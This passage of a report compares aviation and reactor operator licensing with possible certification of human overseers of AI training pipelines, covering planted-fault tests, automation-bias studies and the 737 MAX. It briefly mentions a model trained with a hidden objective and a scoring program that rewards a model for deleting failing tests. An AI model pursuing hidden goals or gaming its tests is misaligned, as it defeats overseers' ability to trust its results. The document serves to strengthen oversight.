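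An airline in the programme starts with a job task analysis that covers crew skills as well as flying. Its pilots must still show that they can perform individual procedures and manoeuvres. They then fly a complete simulated trip as a crew, known as a line operational evaluation. For example, a minor electrical fault before departure might seem harmless until bad weather closes the destination and the fault limits which other airports the crew can use. The examiner checks whether anyone remembered the fault, whether the first officer mentioned it, and whether the captain listened.

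Airlines may propose replacing some standard requirements, including the practical test, with their own. The FAA must approve the changes, and the airline must keep collecting data to show that its version is at least as safe. Any requirement that the approved programme doesn't specifically address still applies.

Whole-flight tests are more realistic, but they make crews harder to compare. A crew that handles the first problem well may face an easier flight afterwards than one that handles it badly. A strong captain can also make up for a weak first officer, so the FAA assesses both the crew and the individuals, whereas the NRC's initial test grades only individuals.

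### What makes a simulator good enough

The usual reactor simulator is a copy of one control room. Under NRC regulations, this "plant-referenced" simulator must respond to the operator as that plant would in normal operation, disturbances and accidents. Its owner must keep testing it and correct any differences from the plant. The NRC can approve another kind of simulator, or the plant itself, for the test. At sites where the simulator copies only one of several reactors, examiners cover the differences in the walkthrough.

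Even a good simulator can malfunction during an exam, and without rules for this, a candidate might fail for reacting sensibly to a software bug. The NRC tells examiners to stop a scenario if the simulated plant appears to gain or lose mass or energy without cause, if the panels show something nobody can explain, or if an unplanned fault draws the candidates away from the expected response. The chief examiner decides whether the problem affected the candidates and, once the simulator is working again, whether to replace the scenario, restart it or resume from a particular event.

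The FAA grades full flight simulators from Level A to Level D. To qualify one, the operator runs it through standard tests and compares the results with data from the real aircraft, usually recorded in flight. The differences must be within set tolerances. Level D simulators must meet the strictest requirements for motion, visual display and sound, and an experienced pilot can earn a type rating in one without first flying the aircraft.

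Both agencies can compare a simulator with the real aircraft or plant, because engineers have measured how the aircraft flies and how the plant responds. Where engineers lack measurements, as with severe accidents, they can calculate from well-tested physics.

### How much three catches prove

Even a perfect simulator gives a small sample. Suppose an examiner tests a reviewer of AI-written code with three changes, each containing a planted fault, and the reviewer catches all three. If each catch is independent, a reviewer who detects a fraction p of such faults has a p³ chance of catching all three, so one who detects only half would get a perfect score one time in eight.

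When a reviewer catches three out of three faults, the lowest catch rate p that the result supports at 95% confidence is the rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. Solving p³ = 0.05 gives p = 0.37, so the result is good evidence only that the reviewer catches more than about 37% of such faults. For n catches in a row, the formula is p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Planted faults caught, with none missed | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
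|---|---|
| 3 | above 37% |
| 10 | above 74% |
| 20 | above 86% |
| 59 | above 95% |

To show a rate of 95%, the reviewer must catch 59 faults in a row, because someone with exactly that rate has slightly more than a 5% chance of catching 58 in a row and slightly less than a 5% chance of catching 59. If the examiner allows one miss, the test needs 93 faults. Even a reviewer who catches 99% of faults has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 without a miss.

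A test with 59 planted faults would last about 98 hours if one change in five contained a fault and each change took 20 minutes to review.

The reactor test has the same problem. A candidate who completes all 15 tasks has shown a success rate above 82% on similar tasks, and someone with a 70% success rate still has a 30% chance of completing the 12 needed to pass. But the NRC's examiners also see how a candidate reaches the result and can ask about the reasoning, and the candidate has passed a written examination and a long training programme. Certifying overseers of AI would require other evidence like this, because a test would contain too few planted faults to judge them by those alone.

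### How well people catch errors in AI output

Experiments suggest that people often miss AI errors, so a short test may not be enough to show who can catch them reliably. Many of these experiments study automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, and most of the best ones come from medicine.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper mainly about legal liability, cites a 2023 randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans, with and without AI help. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI's help. Because this figure covers only errors, we can't tell from it how often the clinicians caught the AI's mistakes or whether they did better overall with its help.

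*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, comes closer to measuring a detection rate. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 45%.

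Training in AI doesn't seem to keep people from being misled by its mistakes either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had already taken a course on AI received advice from a language model as they diagnosed six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, while the others scored 85%. The trial was small and used written cases, so it may not reflect what happens with real patients.

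There is less evidence about people who build AI. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. Three teams found it, and the one that failed had less access to the model and its training data. The teams' task was much closer to an evaluation lead's job than reading a mammogram is, but the study covered only one model and four teams. By the same arithmetic as before, three successes out of four support only the claim that the success rate is above about 25%. The teams also knew to look for problems, while overseers at work may have no particular reason to suspect any.

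None of these experiments measures how often an AI developer's staff catch faults in ordinary work. The medical results may not carry over, for instance because code reviewers can run the code they are checking and radiologists have no direct equivalent. But the studies do make it risky to assume that qualified people will notice when an AI system is wrong.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. These rules cover the use of AI systems, not their development, but the testing problem is similar. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseer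 about automation bias. Researchers could instead have overseers monitor a system for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the system correctly.

The checklist needs few resources, but an overseer could satisfy every item and still miss the errors. Experiments measure whether overseers catch errors, but they need specialist staff, and the results from one setting may not apply in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear answer. The 2025 trial shows why a checklist is weak evidence that an overseer will catch errors, since the doctors' course would have satisfied the relevant item.

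### What a simulator of an AI pipeline could be

A code reviewer's job would be the easiest to simulate because the candidate could work almost exactly as on a normal day. Examiners could provide a copy of the developer's software, the usual review tools and a set of AI-written changes, some with faults that engineers had planted and confirmed. Most of the changes should be sound, and the examiner should score both missed faults and sound changes wrongly blocked. Otherwise, a candidate could get full marks by rejecting everything. In a set of 40 changes, eight of them faulty, that candidate would catch all eight but wrongly block the other 32. The examiner could also ask a candidate who approved a sound change what it does and what might break it, which would expose an approval based only on the AI's own explanation.

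Training runs are harder to simulate than reactors. The simplest simulator would replay the measurements from an old run at higher speed. The candidate could spot signs of trouble, but the replay would be useless once the candidate changed a setting, because it couldn't show how the run would have responded. A reactor simulator calculates the plant's response to whatever the operator does. Engineers have no equally reliable way to calculate how a large training run will respond to an unusual change.

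Developers could get around this by restarting the old run from a saved copy several times, making a different plausible decision each time, and recording the results. This might be very expensive for a large model, and candidates would sometimes do something the engineers hadn't thought of. Alternatively, the candidate could supervise a live run of a model small enough to train in an hour. The run would respond to every decision, but small models may not develop the same faults as large ones. Engineers could check a replay against the original run, but they would have nothing to check a simulator of the next, larger model against, because nobody has trained that model yet.

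The length of the test is another problem. The NRC lets examiners speed up slow parts of a scenario, as long as they tell the candidates and leave enough time for the work. In a run that lasts for weeks, much of the difficulty may lie in staying alert when nothing has happened for days, and a two-hour test would not measure that.

The idea of critical tasks carries over well to AI training. "Halt the run if the loss jumps" has the same defect as the NRC's pump example. It sets no deadline, so a lead who halted the run a week later would have complied. A better standard would require the lead to halt the run before the software deletes the last saved copy of the model that predates the fault. A warning from the data checks would be the cue, the worsening measurements would be the feedback, and the saved copy would make success possible.

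Release approvers would need a different test. Their decision resembles judging how serious a reactor emergency is, because a short exercise would not show them whether they were right. Examiners could follow the NRC and test this judgment as an administrative task. The candidate would get a file of evaluation results with a known defect, such as a contaminated test, decide what to do, and defend the decision. As with the written questions, the examiner could mark only the points on which experts agree.

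A test in the style of the Advanced Qualification Program could cover all of these jobs together. The run lead might dismiss a small warning about the data, the evaluation lead might get a surprisingly good score because of the same data problem, and the release approver might be the last person who could connect the two. This would test whether people pass on their doubts, which separate tests for each job would miss. The exercise should use recorded output from the AI agents, or at least one fixed version of them, because two crews could otherwise get quite different answers to the same question.

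Candidates know when they are taking any of these tests, so they will look for faults more carefully than they do in ordinary work, when dozens of changes are waiting and almost every one may be sound. A developer could reduce this effect by occasionally planting faults in normal work without warning, with someone recording each fault and removing it before it could do harm. Airport security already does something like this, using software that adds images of forbidden items to X-rays of real bags.

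Planting faults in normal work would also make it easier to collect a large enough sample. At one fault a week, a reviewer would reach 59 in a little over a year, without sitting through 98 hours of testing. But the result would be the reviewer's average performance over that year, and the tools, the code and the AI writing the changes might all be different by the end.

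## Type ratings: when a changed system needs a new examination

A candidate passes an examination on a particular version of a system. Aircraft and reactors also change, although slowly, and the FAA and the NRC have rules about how much a machine can change before its operators need more training or a new test.

### One type, or one plant

The FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2016), a circular on how the agency assesses new and modified aircraft, describes the type rating as one-time and permanent. American pilots need one for any jet and for most other large aircraft. A type is a group of similarly designed aircraft. The Airbus A320 and A321 share a type. All versions of the Boeing 737 also share one, so a pilot rated on one 737 doesn't need a new rating to fly a longer version. The Boeing 747-400, however, has a separate rating from earlier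 747s.

A reactor operator's licence is narrower than a type rating because it is good only for a named facility. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* also limits it to the controls that the licence specifies. An operator can hold a licence for several reactors only if the NRC considers them comparable, which means that the same company designed their steam supply systems, they run at about the same power, and the training covers the differences between them.

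An operator licensed at a comparable reactor can ask the NRC to waive the examination for a second one. The agency has accepted 520 hours of licensed work (13 full-time weeks) in the previous two years as enough experience. When a plant adds a reactor, the NRC also looks for evidence that the operator has passed a written examination and job performance measures on the differences between the reactors, which might include the positions of instruments or the emergency procedures.

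Part 53, the NRC's alternative licensing route, ties an operator's licence less closely to one plant. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. The law firm Orrick expects it to reduce the need for site-specific licensing at some plants (*NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, no credible human error may disable the safety features of a self-reliant-mitigation plant. Its operators' automatic licence covers the facility or facilities where they are employed, according to the Code's *Generally licensed reactor operators*. The NRC needs to know less about each operator's grasp of a plant when the plant's safety depends less on its operators.

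### How the FAA grades a difference

When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, a group of FAA specialists called the Flight Standardization Board recommends what training pilots need to fly it. The board compares the new version with a "base" aircraft that the pilots already fly and grades the differences from A to E.

| Level | Kind of difference | Usual training | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
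| A | Minor or obvious | Reading a bulletin or a revised manual page | None at the time |
| B | A system or procedure that needs explaining | Lecture, video or computer lesson | A check on that task or system |
| C | A system that pilots must practise using | A device that reproduces the system | A check on a suitable device |
| D | Differences that affect whole manoeuvres | A device that can fly manoeuvres in real time | A partial proficiency check |
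| E | Differences that need the most realistic practice | A full flight simulator or the aircraft | A full proficiency check |

Training at level E normally means a new type rating. Aircraft approved under the same design certificate share a rating if the training differences are no greater than level D. In the FAA's example, the change from the earliest 737s to the -600 to -900 series is graded D, so it does not require a new rating.

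The grades for training and checking can differ. An earlier edition of the circular, the FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2013), also graded currency, meaning how recently a pilot must have used a system or practised a manoeuvre. The 2016 revision dropped those grades, but the board can still set currency requirements.

The board's main tests use FAA pilots who are experienced on the base aircraft:

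- T1 checks whether the two aircraft are equivalent for a pilot. The FAA pilots fly the new aircraft without any training on it. If they pass, the differences are level A or B.
- T2 compares how the aircraft handle, again without training. A safety pilot may work the radios and checklists but may not coach. Failure means level E and a separate rating.
- T3 tries out the manufacturer's proposed training. The pilots take the course, pass a flight check and then fly realistic trips, with ordinary weather and air traffic control, to show up problems that a short check might miss.
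- T5 assesses the full training course for a new type, or for an aircraft that failed T2 or T3.

T4 covers requests to relax the currency rules, and T6 covers whether take-offs and landings in one aircraft can count towards recent experience in another.

These tests measure what pilots can do, which is a better guide to their training needs than the number of parts that changed. Pilots may need only a bulletin about a new engine if the aircraft handles as before, but they might need hours of practice with a small piece of software. The FAA can skip the flight tests, however, if analysis shows that a change doesn't affect handling or significantly alter procedures, and the manufacturer can supply some of the data for that analysis.

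### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more efficient version of an aircraft that thousands of pilots already flew. Its engines were larger and sat further forward, and tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the air.

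On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 down repeatedly until it crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide.

Before the first crash, neither the pilots' manual nor the training for pilots moving from earlier 737s described MCAS. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on Lion Air Flight 610 that this omission had made it harder for crews to respond properly. The FAA had graded the difference training as level B, so a 737 pilot could qualify for the MAX with a computer lesson and no simulator session.

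Boeing had strong commercial reasons to want that grade, because simulator sessions are expensive and take pilots away from work. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. Notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting include a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification and training requirements. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

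Boeing also changed MCAS during development, extending it in 2016 from rare high-speed manoeuvres to low speeds and letting it move the tail about four times as far. In March of that year, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual, and the FAA agreed. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General (2020), in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft*, found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the expansion, but the staff responsible for pilot training told the Inspector General that they did not.

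In a January 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. In 2022, a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud. Regardless of intent, the board decided what training to require without knowing how the system worked, and its 2017 report on the MAX did not mention MCAS.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. Boeing had to change the software so that MCAS compared both sensors, activated only once each time the wing reached too steep an angle, and never overpowered a pilot pulling back on the controls. Airlines had to move some wiring and test the sensors. Pilots had to complete new ground training and a session in a full flight simulator, where they experienced an MCAS activation and practised trimming the plane by hand. The MAX kept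 the same type rating as other 737s, so the FAA could have required simulator practice from the start without declaring a new type.

### Who supplies the facts

Under the FAA's process, the company seeking approval, usually the manufacturer, identifies the differences between the aircraft and proposes the grades, the tests and how to interpret the results. The FAA decides whether to accept these proposals, and its own pilots fly the tests. But these pilots are unlikely to discover a system that activates only in unusual conditions if nobody has told them to create those conditions.

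The FAA depends on manufacturers because they know the design best, and repeating all of their engineering would take almost as many engineers. In response to the crashes, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that tightened the duty to disclose. Manufacturers of new airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical flight control without a command from the crew, including how it can fail.

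A certificate for AI overseers would have a worse form of the same weakness. Boeing built the MAX, but airlines employed the pilots, and some airlines had reason to ask for more training. An AI developer builds the pipeline and also employs its overseers. If a new type of pipeline required a new examination, the developer would have to take its best-informed people off their work, perhaps just before a release, so it would have a strong incentive to describe the change as small.

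Software developers normally record every change to their code, with its date and author, so an examiner with access to that record could check the developer's list of differences against it. But the record could contain many thousands of changes, and a harmless-looking edit might matter a great deal, so somebody who understood the pipeline would still have to pick out the important ones.

### How fast AI systems change

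A type rating course typically takes an airline pilot a month or two, and a reactor licence class usually takes 18 months to two years. The NRC's schedule for preparing a reactor examination starts about 240 days before the examination date, and a plant that writes its own examination must submit a draft 75 days ahead. The NRC estimates that each such examination takes about 2,250 hours of work.

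AI developers work on a much shorter timescale. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, the day the ARC Prize Foundation published its test scores for the model. Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September ("Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here," 9to5Mac, September 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September ("Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5," Reuters, September 2026). Before the end of September, the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp had reported the announcement of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

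The first two intervals are 39 and 21 days. If examiners had begun preparing a reactor-style examination on the day Opus 5 came out, candidates would have sat it in March 2027. Even the lighter aviation process would struggle to keep up. The FAA says 60 days' notice is enough for it to review most airlines' difference training, and Opus 5.5 came out exactly 60 days after Opus 5.

These dates exaggerate the problem in one way. The models belong to different product lines, so Fable 5.1 did not necessarily replace Opus 5. A new model also doesn't necessarily mean a new pipeline. A developer could train two models with nearly the same software, and an overseer who understood the first run would understand most of the second.

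But pipelines can also change substantially between releases. Engineers may replace a data filter or a scoring program at any time, without the public seeing it. A release can also change the pipeline, because developers use their models to write the code for the next ones. When Anthropic's engineers start using a new version of Claude, the reviewers are checking code from a different model. The review tools may look the same while the mistakes in the code become rarer, subtler or different in kind.

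Reactor plants can partly solve this problem by "freezing" their procedures, which means training and testing candidates on one fixed version even if the plant has since changed its procedures. The NRC prefers a late freeze, to keep the gap between the two versions small, and expects the plant to teach candidates any later changes before they are licensed. Even so, some candidates have failed the written examination because they answered from the version they had seen in the control room. At least one plant tested candidates on emergency procedures that it hadn't introduced yet, and the NRC held back their licences until it had.

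A frozen examination for AI overseers would be much harder to manage, because there would be far more changes to teach afterwards. The NRC's delay suggests that a developer could instead keep its old pipeline until enough overseers had qualified on the new one, just as an airline can't fly a new type until it has rated pilots. This would slow development, giving developers another reason to avoid calling anything a new type.

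### What could count as a new type of pipeline

The FAA asks whether people who know the old version can handle the new one. This seems a better basis for requiring a new examination. Requiring one after every change would be unworkable, and requiring one only after a release would miss the changes that matter. The FAA's levels could apply to a pipeline roughly as follows.

| Change | Likely treatment | Reason |
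|---|---|---|
| A dashboard shows the same measurements in a new layout | Notice (A) | Overseers will see the difference at once |
| A new filter removes some data before training | Lesson (B) | Overseers need to know what it removes and how it fails |
| A new monitoring tool raises alarms about a run | Practice on the tool (C or D) | Overseers must learn which alarms to trust and what the tool can't detect |
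| Training moves from human ratings to tasks that a program scores | Probably a new type (E) | Models may exploit loopholes in the scoring, so the signs of trouble are different |
| AI agents begin merging code without a person's approval | New type (E) for reviewers | The reviewer's job changes from checking each change to supervising a process |
| A new AI model writes the code | Uncertain | The tools look the same, but the faults may be different |

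These grades are only a first guess and would differ by job. A change in the scoring of training tasks matters to the run lead and the evaluation lead, but may hardly affect someone who reviews the storage software. The FAA similarly sets some requirements for particular pilot positions.

Several small changes could also add up to a new type. If a developer lets agents merge comment corrections, then tests, then minor features, each step might need only a short briefing, but by the end the reviewers would be doing a different job. Examiners could guard against this by comparing the pipeline with the one on which the overseers last qualified rather than with last month's version. The FAA similarly requires airlines to account for the differences between a base aircraft and every other version their pilots fly.

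The last row of the table is the most difficult case and the closest to MCAS. When a new model starts writing the code, the reviewer sees little difference. To find out whether the change matters, the developer could run a version of T1 in which qualified reviewers check the new model's code without extra training, and see whether they still catch the faults.

This test needs fewer faults per person than certifying each reviewer, because the developer can pool the results. Suppose that reviewers caught 80% of faults in the old model's code, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 65%. With the usual statistical settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall), the number of faults needed for each model is about

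(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 135.

At the earlier rate of one faulty change in five and 20 minutes per change, reviewing enough changes to include 135 faults takes 225 hours. Ten reviewers could do that in about three working days each, or six if they also had to review the old model's code for comparison. A developer could just about fit this between two releases, although a careful design would need more faults to allow for differences between reviewers.

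Choosing the faults would be harder than finding the time. As with the written questions, engineers could use only faults they already understand, so a good result would show only that reviewers still catch known kinds of faults. The FAA can fly the new aircraft itself during T1, but it too learns only about the conditions its pilots try.

### Stable knowledge and new faults

Because AI systems change quickly, examiners could test overseers mainly on what stays the same. The statistics of testing will still apply to next year's model. The mathematics of training changes slowly, as do the habits of a good investigator, such as checking the data before blaming the model. A developer can also keep its rules on who may halt a run while replacing everything else. Aviation works partly like this, since a pilot keeps the same basic certificate for life and adds type ratings to it.

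The 737 MAX provides some evidence for this approach. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They had never been told about MCAS, but they switched off the electric motors that moved the tail, a step in an existing emergency procedure, and landed safely. General knowledge of the 737 was enough, although an extra pilot in the cockpit helped them.

The next day's crew also knew the aircraft well. Both pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s and would probably have passed most examinations on the features that the MAX shared with earlier models, but the fault that killed them was in a feature that was new to the MAX. This is probably common, because engineers have had years to find and fix faults in a system's older parts, and operators have had years to practise dealing with the rest.

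A short briefing on the new part may not be enough either. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did switch off the electric motors, but at high speed they couldn't move the tail by hand, and MCAS activated again after they turned the power back on. American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian report gave too little weight to the crew's handling of the aircraft, including its speed. Either way, the pilots had read about the fault but never practised handling it in a simulator.

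The case for testing the newest parts is probably stronger for AI pipelines, because more of the system is new at any time. An overseer could have an excellent grasp of statistics and still not know that last week's scoring program rewards a model for deleting the tests it fails. An examination on stable knowledge would remain valid for years but would not cover faults like that. Covering them would require someone who already understood the new program well enough to write the questions, and the examination might be out of date before it was marked.

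## Keeping the licence: requalification, recent practice and loss of skill

An operator who passed an examination five years ago may have forgotten much of it, even at a plant that has hardly changed. To guard against this, the NRC and the FAA require licence holders to have done the job recently, to show an examiner periodically that they can do it to a standard, and to keep training with an instructor. Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the others. A pilot can fly every week without experiencing an engine failure, or pass a check on engine failures and then go three months without landing an aircraft.

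The main American rules for reactor operators and airline captains are as follows.

| Requirement | Reactor operator | Airline captain |
|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter | Three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the past 90 days |
| Periodic testing | Operating test every year, written examination every two years | Proficiency check in the past 12 months, another check or a simulator course in the past six, and a line check in the past 12 |
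| Continuing training | Back-to-back programmes of up to two years each | Ground and flight training in the past 12 months, and extra flight training in the past six |

### The reactor operator's two-year cycle

The minimum number of shifts comes to 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about a ninth of a full-time job. The eCFR's *Licenses* requires operators to spend those hours doing the work of the licensed position. Anyone who falls short must work at least 40 hours under a licensed operator before returning, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handovers. A plant representative then certifies that the person's qualifications are current, and the rule doesn't require a new examination.

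Operators get almost no practice at emergencies on ordinary shifts, so the training programme has to provide it. The regulation lists 27 manoeuvres and events. Operators must go through 12 of them every year, including start-ups, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years, as far as they apply to the plant. They can use a simulator for any they don't perform on the reactor. The programme must also keep them informed of changes to the plant's design and procedures.

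After six years the NRC can renew the licence if the plant provides evidence that the operator has worked safely, completed the requalification programme and passed its tests. Operators don't sit the initial examination again, so someone who stays at one plant could work for 30 years after taking it once. Part 53, the newer licensing route, also allows at most 24 months between complete requalification examinations, according to the eCFR. These rules may change, because the NRC is revising its regulations wholesale.

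### Why the later examination follows the training

The initial written examination samples the whole catalogue, regardless of what the plant has taught. For requalification, the regulation still calls for a "comprehensive" written examination that samples the same broad subjects, but it also calls for written tests on what the requalification programme has covered. The results must show where operators need retraining and, together with the plant's operating experience, help to determine the next round of lectures.

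A plant can replace the regulation's list of lectures and exercises with a "systems approach to training". Trainers analyse the job, derive learning objectives from it, and base both teaching and testing on those objectives, which ties the test to the training even more closely.

The regulation gives no reason for this difference, but the two examinations serve different purposes. The NRC uses the first to decide whether to license someone it knows little about, and a random sample works well for that. The second is mainly for finding weaknesses in people who have already passed. A random sample is poor at that, because it may include only one or two questions on a system, too few to tell ignorance from bad luck. If a plant has just spent a week teaching emergency electrical power, ten questions on it will show much more clearly who needs more teaching.

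A test taken soon after a course mostly measures what people remember from that course. It doesn't show what they have forgotten about subjects the plant last taught three years ago. For AI overseers, however, tying the test to recent training would at least help to cover the newest parts of a pipeline.

### The airline pilot's checks

Airline captains face two kinds of check. The proficiency check covers a set list of procedures and manoeuvres, usually in a simulator. According to the eCFR, if a pilot fails a manoeuvre, the check pilot can give extra training during the check and have them try again. Pilots who still don't perform satisfactorily can't fly for the airline until they pass a new check. The line check is an ordinary flight on a typical route, with a check pilot observing. First officers have longer intervals between checks and can meet the proficiency requirement with approved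 simulator courses instead.

Under the eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, pilots may make their three take-offs and landings in a suitable simulator. A pilot who misses the 90-day limit must make three more take-offs and landings under a check pilot. These must include a take-off with the most critical engine failed, an instrument landing in the lowest visibility the airline is allowed to accept, and a landing to a full stop. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes such simulator sessions as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights, who may spend many hours in the air without making a landing. According to the eCFR, the FAA reserves the term "requalification training" for crew members who have missed a training or checking deadline.

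A proficiency check can replace some of a pilot's recurrent flight training but, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, not "extended envelope" training. In this training, pilots fly by hand at very low speeds and with unreliable airspeed readings, and recover from stalls and other upsets. The FAA evidently wants pilots to be taught these skills and to practise them, not just to show in a check that they can manage a manoeuvre once.

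### What pilots keep and what they lose

In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots in instrument flying, stopped them from flying, and tested them again four months later. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and working the controls, but became significantly worse at cognitive tasks, such as remembering the steps of a procedure, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

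Airline pilots rarely stop flying for four months, but automation now does much of the work that used to keep their skills fresh. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator at NASA. The pilots flew with various parts of the automation switched off. A second pilot did whatever they asked but offered no advice.

The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well. Only two of the 16 pilots said that they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off, yet few made serious errors when they flew that way. Partial automation sometimes caused more trouble than none. When the pilots worked the controls by hand during abandoned landings but kept the automatic throttle and the display that showed them how to steer, they missed the assigned speed by more than ten knots on 12 of 32 occasions. With those aids off, they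 missed it by that much on two of 32. An overseer who takes over halfway through an AI agent's task may face a similar problem, because the overseer can easily lose track of which parts the agent is still doing.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to give up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Nearly all could still tune the older navigation equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

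The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and disabled the system that would have announced them. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but fewer found the cause:

- With a faulty altimeter, 81% diagnosed the problem, but 75% strayed from their altitude.
- With a faulty heading indicator, 56% diagnosed the problem and 38% strayed from their heading.
- With false airspeed readings, 94% diagnosed the problem, but 94% also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off four or more times.

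Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

The experiment tested these pilots on only one day, so it doesn't show how much skill they had lost. Nobody had tested them before they moved to automated aircraft, and there was no comparison group without automation. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suspect that pilots keep their skills better if they actively follow what the computer is doing, but weaker pilots may just be more easily distracted.

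Later work is less reassuring about hand-eye skills. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Other differences between long-haul and short-haul pilots might explain part of the gap.

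General research on forgetting supports the same conclusion. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Winfred Arthur and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles. The average loss of skill was 0.1 standard deviations after less than a day without practice and 1.4 after more than a year, and people lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones.

Researchers have studied skill loss much less in reactor operators than in pilots, perhaps because the rules require operators to train too often to forget much. Crews at American plants typically return to training every five or six weeks, so nobody knows how a crew would perform after a year away from it. The closest experiments use students. In *Counteracting Skill Decay* (2014), Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank taught students to run a simulated process plant and found that those who practised again during the gap before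 the final test kept more of the skill. The students had learned only one procedure, though, and an operator has to remember hundreds.

### People who work with AI

Programmers who use AI may lose a skill they once had, or they may never understand a particular piece of code because they didn't work it out themselves. Most experiments so far have measured understanding of new material soon after the work, so they address the second problem.

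In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task with a software library they hadn't used before. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults. The AI group finished the task about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant for explanations scored higher than those who left the work to it.

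How much work people hand over to AI also seems to matter. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website using either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those with the agent scored substantially lower when asked to recall their own code and explain its purpose. Both groups used AI, so the study can't show how either would have done without it.

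The task in *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) was closer to an AI developer's, because participants had to add to existing software. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, helped them work faster, but they understood the software no better than they did without it. One participant passed all 13 of the automatic tests but scored only 5 out of 13 on comprehension. The result is milder than the other two, since it shows no gain in understanding rather than a loss, but it suggests that working code is poor evidence that its author understands it.

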